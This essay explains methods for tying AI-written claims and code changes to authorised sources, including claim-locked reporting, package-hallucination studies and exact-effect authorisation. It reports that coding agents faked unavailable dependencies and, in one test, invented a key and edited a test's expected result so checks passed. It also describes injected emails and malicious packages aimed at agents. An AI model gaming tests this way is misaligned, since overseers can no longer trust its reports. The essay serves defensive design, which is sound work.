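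A rule that lets a paper determine a claim's strength also needs to specify which part of the paper to use, because a paper can state the same claim more strongly in one part than in another. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a model rate how strongly different parts of papers stated the main result. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the abstract and conclusion tended to make stronger claims than the discussion.

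Omissions are hard to notice because everything on the page may be correct. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes an answer that discussed how much computation a method needs but missed the exponential growth behind it, which was the paper's central point. *How Data Narratives Go Wrong* (2026) suggests that when a claim seems cherry-picked, software could display the excluded data beside it, but somebody still has to decide which data the claim should have covered.

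A correctly copied number can also describe the wrong thing. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked three agents 540 questions about US company filings. One question was how many Take-Two Interactive shares the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which was in a filing but was the holding of only one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

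In what Zhu and colleagues call "right number, wrong account" errors, the digits match the source but the company, quantity, period, unit or scope does not. Such errors affected 6% of the claims they scored for Claude Opus 5.5, 5% for GPT-6 Astra and 15% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and made up 82%, 77% and 68% of each agent's failing claims, respectively. Excluding cases of correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs lowers those shares to 72%, 62% and 54%, so a check on digits alone would still miss most of the errors. Questions about groups of firms were the hardest. About 91% of claims passed the check on digits, but fewer than half passed the check on what the number referred to. Only nine groups were available for this test.

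### Text with pointers in it

The simplest way to control the numbers in prose is to let code insert them. Older programs did this with hand-written templates, which can rule out invented facts but take a lot of work and may sound robotic. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues had a language model write the template instead in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023). Their method, SymGen, gives the model structured data, such as the statistics of a basketball game. Where the text needs a value, the model writes a symbolic reference such as `{{ visitor.city }}`, and code replaces it with "Portland". A reference can also contain a calculation, such as adding the first two quarters to get the half-time score.

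Human checkers judged that over 99% of the references in 20 basketball summaries pointed to the right statistic. Searching the finished text for matching numbers got only 35% or 46% right, depending on the model, because the same number can appear in many places in a table.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues planted wrong statistics in some summaries and asked 60 people to check them. People who had references showing where each number came from took 20% less time and felt 5% more confident, but they were no better at finding errors. The words around a correctly referenced number can also be wrong. For example, a model could give both teams' correct scores but describe a one-point win as a crushing victory.

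*AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents* (Piscitelli, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) extends the method from numbers to words. Its tool uses Fluid, a programming language that tracks which data each result depends on. One AI agent looks for phrases that code could compute, such as "better than" or "largest", and another writes a query to produce each phrase. In one article, a query compares two accuracy scores to produce the words "does not further improve". If the scores change so that the comparison reverses, the text becomes "further improves". A reader can hover over the phrase to see the scores behind it.

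The tool runs each query and checks that it produces the original phrase. If it doesn't, the model tries again using the error message. The author then inspects the result and approves or rejects it. When the query produces a different phrase, the author can adopt that phrase, which may correct a false claim. The data can therefore determine the direction of a claim, but the author must confirm that the query compares the right things.

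Piscitelli and colleagues tested the tool with GPT-4o on part of SciGen, a collection of tables from scientific papers and the text describing them. The model wrote a correct query 74.9% of the time when it could see the phrase it had to produce, and 57.1% when it could not. The success rate was 97% for highest and lowest values, 77% for simple lookups, 20% for differences and 0% for rankings. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models would probably do better.

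A query can also produce the right words for the wrong reason. In one test, the model wrote a query that looked up the running time of a system called LSTM2 instead of LSTM. The error wasn't visible in the finished text. The researchers found such errors by changing the tables and rerunning the queries. Of 300 test runs, 121 contained at least one error of this kind, although 42 of those eventually succeeded. The tool doesn't yet run these tests itself, so authors have to catch the mistakes by inspecting the data behind each phrase.

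Fluid handles the direction of a comparison better than its strength. The researchers haven't yet covered words such as "slightly", "significantly" and "usually", whose meaning depends on context. In their model solution for one article, code chooses between "better" and "worse", but the word "significantly" before it is fixed text, so it would remain even if the difference shrank to almost nothing.

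### Proof-Carrying Numbers and its successors

Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, leaves the model to write the numbers but checks them just before the reader sees them. A trusted data source supplies each figure as a structured claim:

c = ⟨claim_id, indicator, entity, time, v*, u, m⟩

Here v* is the value, u is its unit, and m holds other details, such as the dataset version. The model must put each number inside a tag with the claim's identifier. The display code looks up the claim and compares the tagged number with v* under a stated policy. The policy may require an exact match or accept rounding, a change of scale such as thousands, or a word such as "about" with a value within a set margin.

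The display code marks a tagged number that passes its check, puts a warning on one that fails, and leaves untagged numbers unmarked. In Solatorio's demonstration, the World Bank's figure for the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 was 5.69201612823412%. The model wrote 5.69%, and the display code flagged it because the policy required an exact match. Text planted in a document can't forge the mark, because the display code places the marks.

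The comparison covers only the number in a sentence. If a model wrote that Indonesia's economy grew by 5.69% and attached the identifier of the Philippine claim, the number could pass under a rounding policy. A careful reader might notice the mismatch from the details attached to the mark, but Solatorio warns that people may mistake a mark on a number for a guarantee of everything around it.

Later systems check more but leave similar gaps. *FinVeriQA* (2026), a system that answers questions about companies, rejects any draft containing a number that its own code didn't compute, but it doesn't check that the number belongs to the right company, that a cited passage supports its sentence, or that the answer covers every part of the question. *Same-Number Citation Swaps* (2026) tested a checker called Jev by moving citations between cells that held the same number with different meanings. The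 test showed a trade-off between catching wrong citations and keeping valid ones.

Other developers control whole claims rather than individual numbers. In *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026), code determines which statements an agent may assert as fact, and the model only phrases them. Each statement is tied to a source, a company and a type of claim. *ResearchLoop* (2026) keeps a ledger of the claims allowed in a research paper and the evidence each one requires. For example, a record showing that a protocol stores fingerprints of its files would support a claim about what the protocol does, but not a claim that the fingerprints make research more reproducible.

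### How claim-locked reporting works

The most detailed test of this approach came in August 2026. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, proposed claim-locked reporting, which fixes each claim's source, numbers, direction and permitted strength before a model writes any prose. A report passes through six stages:

1. An evidence record holds results that a statistical analysis has already produced, such as counts, effects and their directions.
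2. A claim builder turns the record into a claim ledger, the list of claims the report may make. It creates a claim only if it can link every required field to a result in the record.
3. A risk auditor compares each claim with a fixed list of risks, including unsupported numbers, reversed directions, excessive scope and overstatement. It can tag a claim but can't change it.
4. A policy controller acts on the tags. It can lower a claim's permitted strength or remove the claim from the report, but it can never raise the strength.
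5. A renderer, which is ordinary code, prints the numbers, tables, names and directions from the ledger.
6. A writer, which is a language model, adds short passages to connect the printed material. If it leaves out a required section, the system produces no report.

This gives most parts of a claim an owner. The people who write the claim builder's rules decide which findings can appear and which facts must appear together. The analysis determines the claim's numbers and direction, and the policy limits its strength.

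A model still has some influence over a claim's strength. In the brain-imaging reports, it helped label how well earlier research supported each claim, and that label set the initial limit on the claim's strength. The researchers froze the labels before generating any reports, but they recommend that experts check or replace the labels.

### From 10,041 brain connections to 8

Fan and colleagues demonstrate the method on brain scans of 428 people, 248 with obesity and 180 of normal weight. They divided the brain into 246 regions, which gives 30,135 pairs, and measured how closely activity in each pair was linked. After correction for multiple comparisons, 10,041 pairs, a third of the total, differed between the two groups. When they added body mass index to the analysis, only 8 of these differences remained.

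The fall is so large because the researchers defined the groups by BMI. Once the analysis accounts for a person's exact BMI, the label "obese" adds almost no information. A sentence claiming that obesity has an independent effect on 10,041 brain connections would be misleading, even though its only number was copied correctly from the right analysis.

The ledger prevents this by putting both counts in one claim.

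| Part of the ledger entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | The summary comparing the two analyses |
| Numbers | 10,041 before adjustment and 8 after, a fall of 99.9% |
| Direction | The effect disappears into BMI after adjustment |
| Risk | The group label and BMI are circular |
| Permitted strength | Cautious |
| Forbidden wording | "Independent obesity effect" and "obesity-specific mechanism" |

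The renderer prints the two counts together, so the writer can't omit the inconvenient one. This works only because someone thought to run the second analysis and wrote a rule linking it to the first. A similar rule would have put the delivery totals beside the late deliveries in the Harlow Paper report.

Code fully controls the numbers it prints, but the limits on wording are instructions to the writer, so the writer can still overstate a claim in the connecting text.

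### Do repeated reports agree?

Fan and colleagues compared seven ways of writing reports about these scans and a second, public set covering 712 people. They used two models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and generated five reports for each combination of model and dataset. The closest competing method was a hybrid template, in which the model chooses the findings and numbers for its slots and code prints them.

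The main measure was how much the numbers in reports on the same evidence overlap. If A and B are the sets of numbers in two reports, the overlap is:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A score of 100% means that both reports contain the same numbers. The researchers also counted sentences that contain a strong word, such as "conclusive", but no cautious word, such as "may".

| Method | Reproducibility | Overstrong sentences per report |
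|---|---|---|
| Free writing from the evidence | 32.3% | 2.95 |
| Added instructions to be faithful | 26.0% | 1.95 |
| Fixed output structure | 22.0% | 1.85 |
| Required links to evidence | 24.1% | 1.50 |
| Checking and rewriting afterwards | 15.2% | 2.75 |
| Hybrid template | 61.1% | 2.25 |
| Claim-locked reporting | 98.5% | 0.75 |

The 98.5% is unsurprising, since code prints the same ledger each time. The gap of 37.4 points between claim-locked reporting and the hybrid template is more informative because code prints the numbers in both. With only 20 reports per method, the gap's 95% confidence interval is wide, from 15 to 60 points.

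Removing parts of the system shows what each one contributes. When the model received the fixed claims but wrote the numbers itself, reproducibility was 85.0%, well above that of the hybrid template. Letting code print the numbers raised it to 98.0%. The risk auditor and policy controller added only half a percentage point to reproducibility, but they cut overstrong sentences from 1.40 to 0.75 per report.

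Four reviewers who didn't know which method had produced each text found the same pattern. They counted an average of 0.60 overstrong sentences in claim-locked reports, 1.85 in hybrid ones and 2.55 in free writing. The reviewers belonged to the research team, so an outside check would be useful. With DeepSeek, claim-locked reporting was also faster than free writing, with a median of 77 seconds per report compared with 112, because the model had less to read and write.

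A highly reproducible report can still be wrong. If the analyst had never added BMI, the ledger would have contained only the 10,041, and every report would have repeated that misleading number while the score stayed close to 100%. The measure also ignores wording and treats numbers within 5% of each other as equal. A low score is easier to interpret, because if the reported numbers change when the evidence hasn't, the model must be determining some of them.

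### Reversed results in clinical trials

In the second experiment, Fan and colleagues tested correctness more directly, using 200 records from Evidence Inference 2.0, a public collection of clinical-trial results in which experts have marked whether a treatment increased or decreased an outcome. They generated 800 short reports with each method. Reproducibility was 100% for claim-locked reporting and 79.5% for the hybrid template. A fixed output structure reached 90.0%, because short reports with few numbers leave less room for variation.

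The researchers inspected by hand the numbers that an automatic check had flagged as missing from the evidence. They found invented statistical results in 5.9% of freely written reports, 2.5% of hybrid reports and none of the claim-locked reports. The other flags came from harmless mismatches and errors in the check. Before this inspection, the hybrid template had appeared better, with an average of 0.11 flagged numbers per report compared with 0.23 for claim-locked reporting.

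A reviewer then read 120 reports from each method, without knowing which method produced which report, and recorded whether each report preserved the direction of the trial's result.

| Method | Preserved | Reversed | Unclear | Reversed, as a share of clear reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free writing | 103 | 14 | 3 | 12.0% |
| Required links to evidence | 102 | 6 | 12 | 5.6% |
| Hybrid template | 102 | 17 | 1 | 14.3% |
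| Claim-locked reporting | 116 | 0 | 4 | 0% |

The hybrid template had the highest reversal rate of all seven methods, so printing numbers with code did not protect the direction. Claim-locked reporting produced no reversals, but its ledger stored the correct direction, which the collection had supplied. The result therefore shows that the method preserves a direction somebody has already worked out. The researchers also left out trials that found no significant difference, which would need a neutral ledger entry to stop the writer from implying that the treatment worked.

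### Why did FActScore rate it lowest?

FActScore, a common automatic measure, splits a text into small factual statements and checks whether a source supports each one. Claim-locked reporting scored 0.552 on this measure on 30 of the trial records, while the other methods scored between 0.770 and 0.856. Claim-locked reporting scored highest, at 0.974, on SelfCheckGPT, which measures whether repeated outputs agree.

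Fan and colleagues attribute the low FActScore to the metric rewarding wording that matches the source. In one trial, an outcome rose from 2.77 to 5.76. The claim-locked report stated this correctly but scored zero because it expressed the increase with the two numbers rather than the source's words. In a drug study where the outcome had fallen, a freely written report stated the opposite but scored a perfect 1.00 because its numbers were in the source.

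These cases show that FActScore can miss a reversed result and reject a correct one. Two examples can't show that the measure's faults explain the whole gap, so the claim-locked reports may have had other weaknesses. The human audit is much better evidence about direction.

### When no record supports the passage

All these results start from a finished analysis. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ProCARE*, extend the approach to agents that also plan and run the analysis. Their system admits a claim q to a report only if it passes two tests:

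Admit(q) = 1 when Trace(q) = 1 and Policy(q) = 1

The trace test checks whether a certificate links the claim to a result, the code that produced it and any assumptions. The policy test checks whether the analysis can support the claim's type and wording. On 36 tasks using liver cancer patients' records, 6% of factual claims lacked support, compared with 26% without the certificates. The main reason for toning down a claim was unsupported causal wording. A certified report can still rest on a poor analysis, and *ProCARE* does not establish causation.

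Some passages have no analysis to cite. The Harlow Paper ledger could contain the claim that 15% of deliveries were late in both years, but not the recommendation to find a second supplier, which depends on how the manager weighs cheap paper against the risk of running out. The company keeps no record of that judgment.

Claims that combine several sources fall in between. In *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (2026), a model compared 1,875 test claims with evidence and sent the 1,270 it found doubtful to a human author. The test sets included many claims that the evidence contradicted or only partly supported, so an ordinary report should need less review. Broad claims about the climate were difficult because the model often had to combine several pieces of evidence. A ledger could list all the sources for such a claim, but someone would still have to decide what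 conclusion they support together.

A record may also lack facts that people know. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (Yu, Mathew and Wang, 2026) describes a working system that drafts bids for public contracts. Code copies the buyer's requirements word for word, and the model leaves a placeholder wherever a person has to set a price. For one contract, a model acting as judge compared the draft with the bid the company's staff had written and rated the draft at least as good in 40 of 55 sections. Of the 70 shortcomings it found, 48 concerned information the system had never received, such as subcontractors' business numbers. A strict ledger would show such gaps, much as a dash does in Rivera's suitability record, but somebody would have to supply the missing facts.

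### Readability and usefulness

Tighter control over claims may make the prose worse. SymGen's short biographies were about as good as ordinary model output when the model had examples to follow, but its basketball summaries generally scored slightly lower. Fan and colleagues didn't test whether readers preferred claim-locked reports or found them easier to use.

Work on the bidding system suggests two risks in giving a writer a structured ledger and a list of forbidden phrases. When Yu and colleagues converted the writing instructions from prose to a nested structure, the number of answers that properly addressed the question fell from 23 of 31 to 15. Their prompt also listed two unwanted ways to open an answer, and 25 of the 26 remaining faults took one of those forms. Both findings come from one fairly small model, and a claim-locked writer has less text to produce, so the risks may be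 smaller for it. A company could still rely less on instructions by having code search the finished report for forbidden phrases, although this would miss paraphrases.

A list of approved claims may also fail to answer the reader's question. One expert quoted in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* complained of responses that correctly reworded a paper without answering what the user had asked. If the finance manager wants to know why deliveries are late and the warehouse record contains only dates, a locked report can't offer a reason. The design in *ResearchLoop*, however, lets a statement without enough evidence stay in the text as a hypothesis or a plan. The agent could then suggest that Harlow Paper is short of drivers and clearly label the suggestion as a guess for someone to check.

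### Can a named author own a whole passage?

For recommendations and judgments, the company could instead treat the passage as one field and make the finance manager its only permitted source. The model could propose a draft, but the manager would determine the text by adopting or rewriting it. This follows the responsibility test for assigning fields and resembles the investigator's signature on a clinical trial form. Readers would also know whose judgment a recommendation reflects.

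The drawback is that one signature covers every sentence. Suppose the fraudster's email led the model to include a line about Harlow Paper's new bank in a two-page assessment. The manager might approve the whole text without noticing that line, which would then carry the manager's authority. The risk is greater if another agent later acts on the text, as it might act on a quotation in an explanatory note.

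The protection a named author gives depends on how much the author does. On another contract, Yu and colleagues measured how much of the system's draft remained after a person had worked on it. The median answer kept 1.2% of the draft's wording, no answer kept more than half, and the person replaced every pricing answer completely, so that person was plainly determining the text. A manager who signs an unchanged draft may have read it just as carefully, but no one can tell that from the record.

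The company can limit what the signature has to cover by still taking the numbers and findings in the manager's passage from a ledger. The manager then has to judge only what follows from them. Software could also mark any sentence that draws on outside material, such as the line about the new bank.

The report as a whole needs an owner responsible for omissions, because an omission may not belong to any one passage. For example, every paragraph about Harlow Paper's deliveries could be accurate and properly approved without any of them mentioning that its prices had risen by a fifth.

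## Does per-value authority work for code?

Suppose the company asks a coding agent to make its payment program accept invoices in euros. The agent adds a package (code that others have published for reuse) to fetch exchange rates. It also gives the program permission to contact the rate service, edits a settings file and writes a function that converts the amounts. The company could decide in advance who may determine most of these things, but this is harder to do for the function because its effect depends on the rest of the program.

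| Part of the change | Example | Who or what could determine it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency | The name and version of the exchange-rate package | The company's list of approved packages |
| File path | The settings file for currencies | The task, which names the folders the agent may edit |
| Limit | Payments above £2,000 need a second approver | The finance department |
| Permission | The program may contact the rate service | The security team |
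| Deployment setting | The new version runs on a test server first | The operations team |
| Logic | The function that converts euros to pounds | No single source |

The first five rows work much like the fields of a payment record, provided each value has its own named place. If a programmer writes the £2,000 limit directly into a function, the host has no field to protect. The company can fix that by moving the limit to a settings file.

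### Invented package names

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker who notices this can publish malware under the invented name and wait for a developer or an agent to install it.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave each of five models about 40,000 programming questions and checked the packages they named against the public registries for Python and JavaScript. The rates are from the November 2026 version of the study.

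| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini's second figure is low partly because the model gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. Earlier versions of the study reported higher rates, from 4.6% to 6.1% of mentions, mainly because Churilov had counted some correct code as wrong. A Python module's name can differ from that of the package containing it, so the same name can be right in an import statement and wrong in an install command. A check has to account for which field the name appears in.

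All five models invented 104 of the same names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. Attackers don't seem to be exploiting this widely yet. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 appeared on a registry within six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. But the models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

Newer models have replaced most of these five, and Churilov did not test agents that can look packages up. TrendAI, a security company, found that coding agents with web search invented about half as many package names as models without it. Agents can also spread mistakes. In January 2026, a researcher at the security firm Aikido found a set of AI-written agent instructions that named react-codeshift, apparently a blend of the real packages jscodeshift and react-codemod, and agents were already trying to run it.

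A registry can show whether a package exists, but anyone can publish on the main public registries, so an attacker can publish a package under a name that a model invented. The permitted source for a dependency should therefore be the company's own approved list. The host can check the name against that list before it enters the manifest, the file that lists the packages a program needs. *YUL* (2026) describes a tool that blocks outdated packages at this point, and notes that making a model less likely to invent names doesn't guarantee that no invented name gets through.

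Results from small models support that caution. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models. Giving them registry information before they answered reduced the rate of invented packages in 18 of 32 combinations of model and programming language. When prompts contained made-up package names, the rate rose by up to 45 percentage points. Checking a package name against an approved list gives the same result however the prompt is worded.

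The registry address should also be a protected field, because an attacker can edit a project's setup instructions to send an agent to a different registry. The owner of an online project needs the same protection, because users often give only the project's name, and the models tested in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) named the wrong owner for 92% of recent trending projects.

A package can have the right name and still contain the wrong code. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) asked agents to set up programs that needed a package they could not obtain. An agent using a system called SetupX made the tests pass anyway in all 16 runs that had no rule against doing so, typically by writing its own stand-in for the package. With a rule in the prompt, it still did so in 15 of 24 runs. In a simpler system that Matter built, a direct rule and a clear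 way to stop and report the problem worked better, and two models faked nothing in 16 runs. To avoid depending on the prompt, a company can compare a digest of the installed package with the digest of the approved one.

### Approving the effect of a code change

A bug fix, like an invoice payment, often has to use outside material, such as a stranger's bug report. CXI uses a typed release for a single value such as a file path, but a patch (a set of edits to a program's files) needs something broader.

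Santos-Grueiro calls this exact-effect authorisation. The host approves the change that the repository will undergo, where a repository is the store of a program's files and their history. In simplified form, the approved object is:

Δ = ⟨repository, base commit, {(path, mode, H(old), H(new))}⟩

The base commit is the saved version of the program that the patch will change. For each file, the record holds its path, its mode (such as whether the computer may run it), and digests of its contents before and after the change. The process works as follows:

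1. The agent proposes a patch.
2. Trusted code works out exactly what the patch would do to the repository.
3. A validator checks the result against the company's rules. It can reject changes outside the permitted folders, changes that switch off automatic tests, and scripts that run when someone installs the program.
4. CXI's gate refuses the action if anything differs from what the validator approved.

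Checking a patch's effect catches things that its text may not show. A path that seems to point to a folder of notes may be a link to the deployment settings, so the trusted code follows the link before the validator checks the path. An approval applies only to the base commit it was given for, because the same edit can behave differently in another version of the program.

Santos-Grueiro applies the same idea to other text that software acts on. For a database command, the approved object includes the parsed command, the role that will run it and the data it may change. For a shell command, it includes the arguments, the working folder and the limits on network and file access.

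### The 400-episode benchmark

Santos-Grueiro tested exact-effect authorisation in 400 episodes in which models worked on code repositories.

| Outcome | Episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent completed the task safely | 231 |
| The software could not parse the model's output | 73 |
| The output was readable, but the change received no authorisation | 61 |
| An authorised change ran but did not complete the task | 35 |

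No unauthorised field, effect or call got past the gate. The agent completed 58% of the tasks, but the figures don't show how many the same models would have completed without CXI. They also don't show how many of the 61 unauthorised changes were harmful and how many were good changes that overly narrow rules rejected.

The last row is the clearest evidence that an authorised change can still be wrong. If the 231 successes and 35 failures make up all the changes that ran, 13% of authorised changes failed to do what the task required. None of these failures counts as an escape, because an escape is an effect without authorisation. For example, if the agent's currency function divides by the exchange rate when it should multiply, the patch can still have the right base commit, a permitted path and exactly the contents the validator approved.

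Passing a benchmark's check doesn't prove that code is correct either. In a separate audit, all 40 tasks passed CXI's authority checks, but only 29 met their requirements without further review. The other 11 had problems such as missing tests or an installation script that someone needed to inspect.

A smaller, scripted test shows that checking the source of each argument can miss problems that checking the effect catches. Across 48 episodes, Santos-Grueiro's approximation of PACT left two gaps, one in the contents of a patch and the other an unauthorised retry. Under a rule about arguments, a whole patch is treated as one value, however many decisions it contains. CXI, which checks the effect, blocked all six unsafe actions in the test and allowed all six clean ones.

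### KIR, a restricted language for buildings

A language that gives every decision a named field would avoid that problem. *A Building as a Repository* (Kuklev, 2026) describes KIR, a language in which agents write computer models of buildings. Architects usually make such models in programs like Revit. In the product that uses KIR, 74% of 407 logged tool calls had been free-form Revit code. KIR replaces that code with 83 operations, such as creating a wall or a door, which its compiler turns into Revit code.

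KIR records one of five origins for each field's value: the agent, a macro that repeats a pattern (such as the floors of a tower), a default for the whole program, a default for that type of operation, or the compiler, which works out some values itself.

KIR records whether an agent chose a value, information that ordinary code loses. If the agent leaves out a wall's height, KIR fills in 3,000 millimetres. If the agent writes 3,000 itself, the compiler produces exactly the same Revit code, but a reviewer can see from KIR's record that the agent chose the height.

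The restricted language also makes several rules easy to enforce:

- A door must belong to a wall, so KIR refuses to attach one to a floor level.
- If an agent asks for "Level 1" in a building whose levels are "Ground Floor" and "First Floor", KIR refuses and lists the two names. It doesn't guess.
- An agent can propose a change with a list of the parts and fields it may touch, and KIR rejects a proposal that goes beyond the list.

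The third rule is close to per-value authority, but the five origins are not, because "written by the agent" could describe a height that came from the client's instructions, the building regulations or a stranger's email. The company would also have to record each value's source and specify which sources are permitted for each field.

KIR's checks have limits too. Kuklev ran 42 test programs, most of them with deliberate faults or unusual features. KIR refused 29 and accepted 13, three of which had real defects. In one of these, a wall's height was given as 3.0, almost certainly meant as metres, but KIR read it as millimetres. Kuklev has not yet compared agents that use KIR with agents that write Revit code directly, so it isn't known whether KIR leads to better buildings.

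A general programming language can't be this restrictive, because programmers need to express things that nobody listed in advance. But a company can use restricted languages for parts of its software. Kuklev compares KIR to Terraform, which lets engineers describe the servers they want and review its planned changes before it makes them. Permissions, limits and deployment settings suit this approach better than the function that converts euros.

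### Ownership of files and lines

Developers already use coarser controls. On GitHub, a widely used service for storing code, a file called CODEOWNERS matches files and folders to people or teams. An administrator can also protect a branch, such as the main version of a program, with rules that can require an owner's approval and passing tests before a change goes in. The rules can also cancel an approval when someone adds to the change, which guards against the same problem as CXI's digests.

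These rules apply to whole files. If one settings file holds both the £2,000 limit and the colour of a button, the same people must approve changes to either. The company can move the limit to a separate file owned by the finance department. It also needs to give the CODEOWNERS file an owner, or an agent could edit the list of people who must approve its work. Even then, an owner may approve a new limit without realising that the agent took it from a stranger's bug report.

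Other tools record where lines came from. Git, which stores the history of most programs, can show which commit last changed each line and the name on that commit. When an agent makes the change, the name may be that of the person who ran the agent. Agent Trace, a draft format that the coding-tool company Cursor published in January 2026, can mark ranges of lines as the work of a person, an AI or both.

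This helps a reviewer decide where to look but, like the AI labels on health records, doesn't show who was allowed to decide what a line does. The last author may also have decided very little. If an agent changes only the spacing on the line that holds the £2,000 limit, Git attributes the line to the agent's commit, although the finance department chose the number.

Some companies set authority even more broadly. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners and used their answers to build a model for assessing organisations. It rates the scope of an agent's authority on a five-level scale, alongside safeguards such as testing and human oversight. Bosch and colleagues propose that the scope should match those safeguards. Matching them could help a company decide whether an agent may edit the payment program at all, but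 it wouldn't determine who may change the limit.

### When two authorised edits combine

The main objection to per-value authority in code is that a program's behaviour doesn't belong to particular lines. Suppose the payments team asks for small invoices to skip approval when the supplier's bank account is in the register, and the supplier team asks for a web page where suppliers can update their bank details. Each team has authority over its part of the program, and the agents carry out both requests correctly.

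Together, the edits let anyone who steals Harlow Paper's password change its account number and receive the next small payment without any employee seeing it. Neither team authorised that. The edits are in different files, so Git can merge them without reporting a conflict, and a check of every line would find an authorised source for each one. In symbols, where e₁ and e₂ are the edits:

Authorised(e₁) ∧ Authorised(e₂) ⇏ Authorised(effect of e₁ and e₂ together)

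Forms have a milder version of this problem, as when one employee may both request and release a payment. But the company can list the dangerous combinations because a form has only a few fields, whereas a large program has far too many possible interactions to list.

Binding an approval to a base commit helps a little. Once the first edit is applied, the second has a different base, so its approval is no longer valid and the validator has to check it again, this time with access to the combined program. However, a validator that checks only paths and installation scripts will approve the second edit again. Binding approvals this way would also mean repeating many approvals for unrelated edits in a busy repository.

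KIR goes further because its compiler tracks which parts of a building depend on which others. It can treat changes to different parts as conflicting, and it commits nothing when its dependency analysis is incomplete. But the merge doesn't examine the building's geometry, and KIR doesn't recheck the rooms around a wall after an agent moves it, although it warns about this before building. Line-by-line rules for ordinary code will have more gaps, since even a language with only 83 operations has these.

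Developers can design the program to reduce the problem. For example, they can make every payment pass through one function and let only that function use the company's bank login. The finance department can then own the function, and the function could refuse to pay any account that has changed since an employee last confirmed it. The two edits would then be harmless together, because neither could send money by another route. This makes one important effect local again, but somebody has to realise in advance that it needs protecting.

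### Authority over what the program must do

The finance department could also own the rule itself: no payment may go to an account that has changed since a named employee last confirmed it. Such a rule is a specification, a precise statement of what a program must or must not do. Any person or model could then write the code, provided a trusted check shows that the finished program satisfies the rule.

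The strongest check is a mathematical proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that having an AI prove its code correct would be better than having people review it. The model can also write the proof, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof. The model therefore needs no authority over individual lines of the code or proof. Authority over the specification still matters, and the company also has to trust the checker.

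Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Developers had already written fuzz tests for these libraries, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. The team turned the tests into specifications, and Claude proved that the programs met them.

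The result covers 239 test entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For any input under 64 MB, the compiled program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check a programmer wrote into the code). *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the scale in its title, and few companies could have paid people to write that much.

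These proofs answer much of the non-locality objection for the properties they cover. Each proof covers the whole compiled program, so it doesn't matter who wrote which line or whether it takes two edits to cause a crash. If somebody changes the code, the old proof no longer applies, and the checker accepts a new one only if the property still holds. The work also found faults that testing had missed. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news article, reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs.

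Almost everyone agrees that a program shouldn't crash, so nobody had to decide whose wishes the specification should reflect. A payment program can send money to a fraudster without crashing. The proofs also apply only to the tested entry points and to a model of one type of computer running Linux.

One part of the project went beyond crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression program, follows RFC 1950, the published standard for its format. Engineers had agreed on this much fuller specification decades earlier. The company has no such document for its payments, so the finance department would have to decide what counts as a change to an account, who may confirm one, and whether a confirmation expires.

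A model could also draft that specification. In a test of Claude Code summarised by ScienceToStartup, Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of a set of programming problems, while the benchmark's own stricter scoring accepted 81.3%. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, but it shows that two reasonable checks can give different results on whether a specification is right. The finance department should therefore review a draft as carefully as the list of protected fields.

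The agent that writes the code must also be unable to change the specification. In one of Matter's tests, a program checked messages against a secret key that the agent could not obtain. The agent invented a key, wrote a replacement package that returned it, and changed the expected result in the test to match. No rule in the prompt or the repository forbade this. If the company uses tests to express what it wants, those tests need an owner and the same protection as a bank account number.

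A specification is also limited to what the program does. A proof could show that the payment program never pays an account without a recorded confirmation, whatever edits the agents make, but not that the clerk who recorded the confirmation actually telephoned Harlow Paper.
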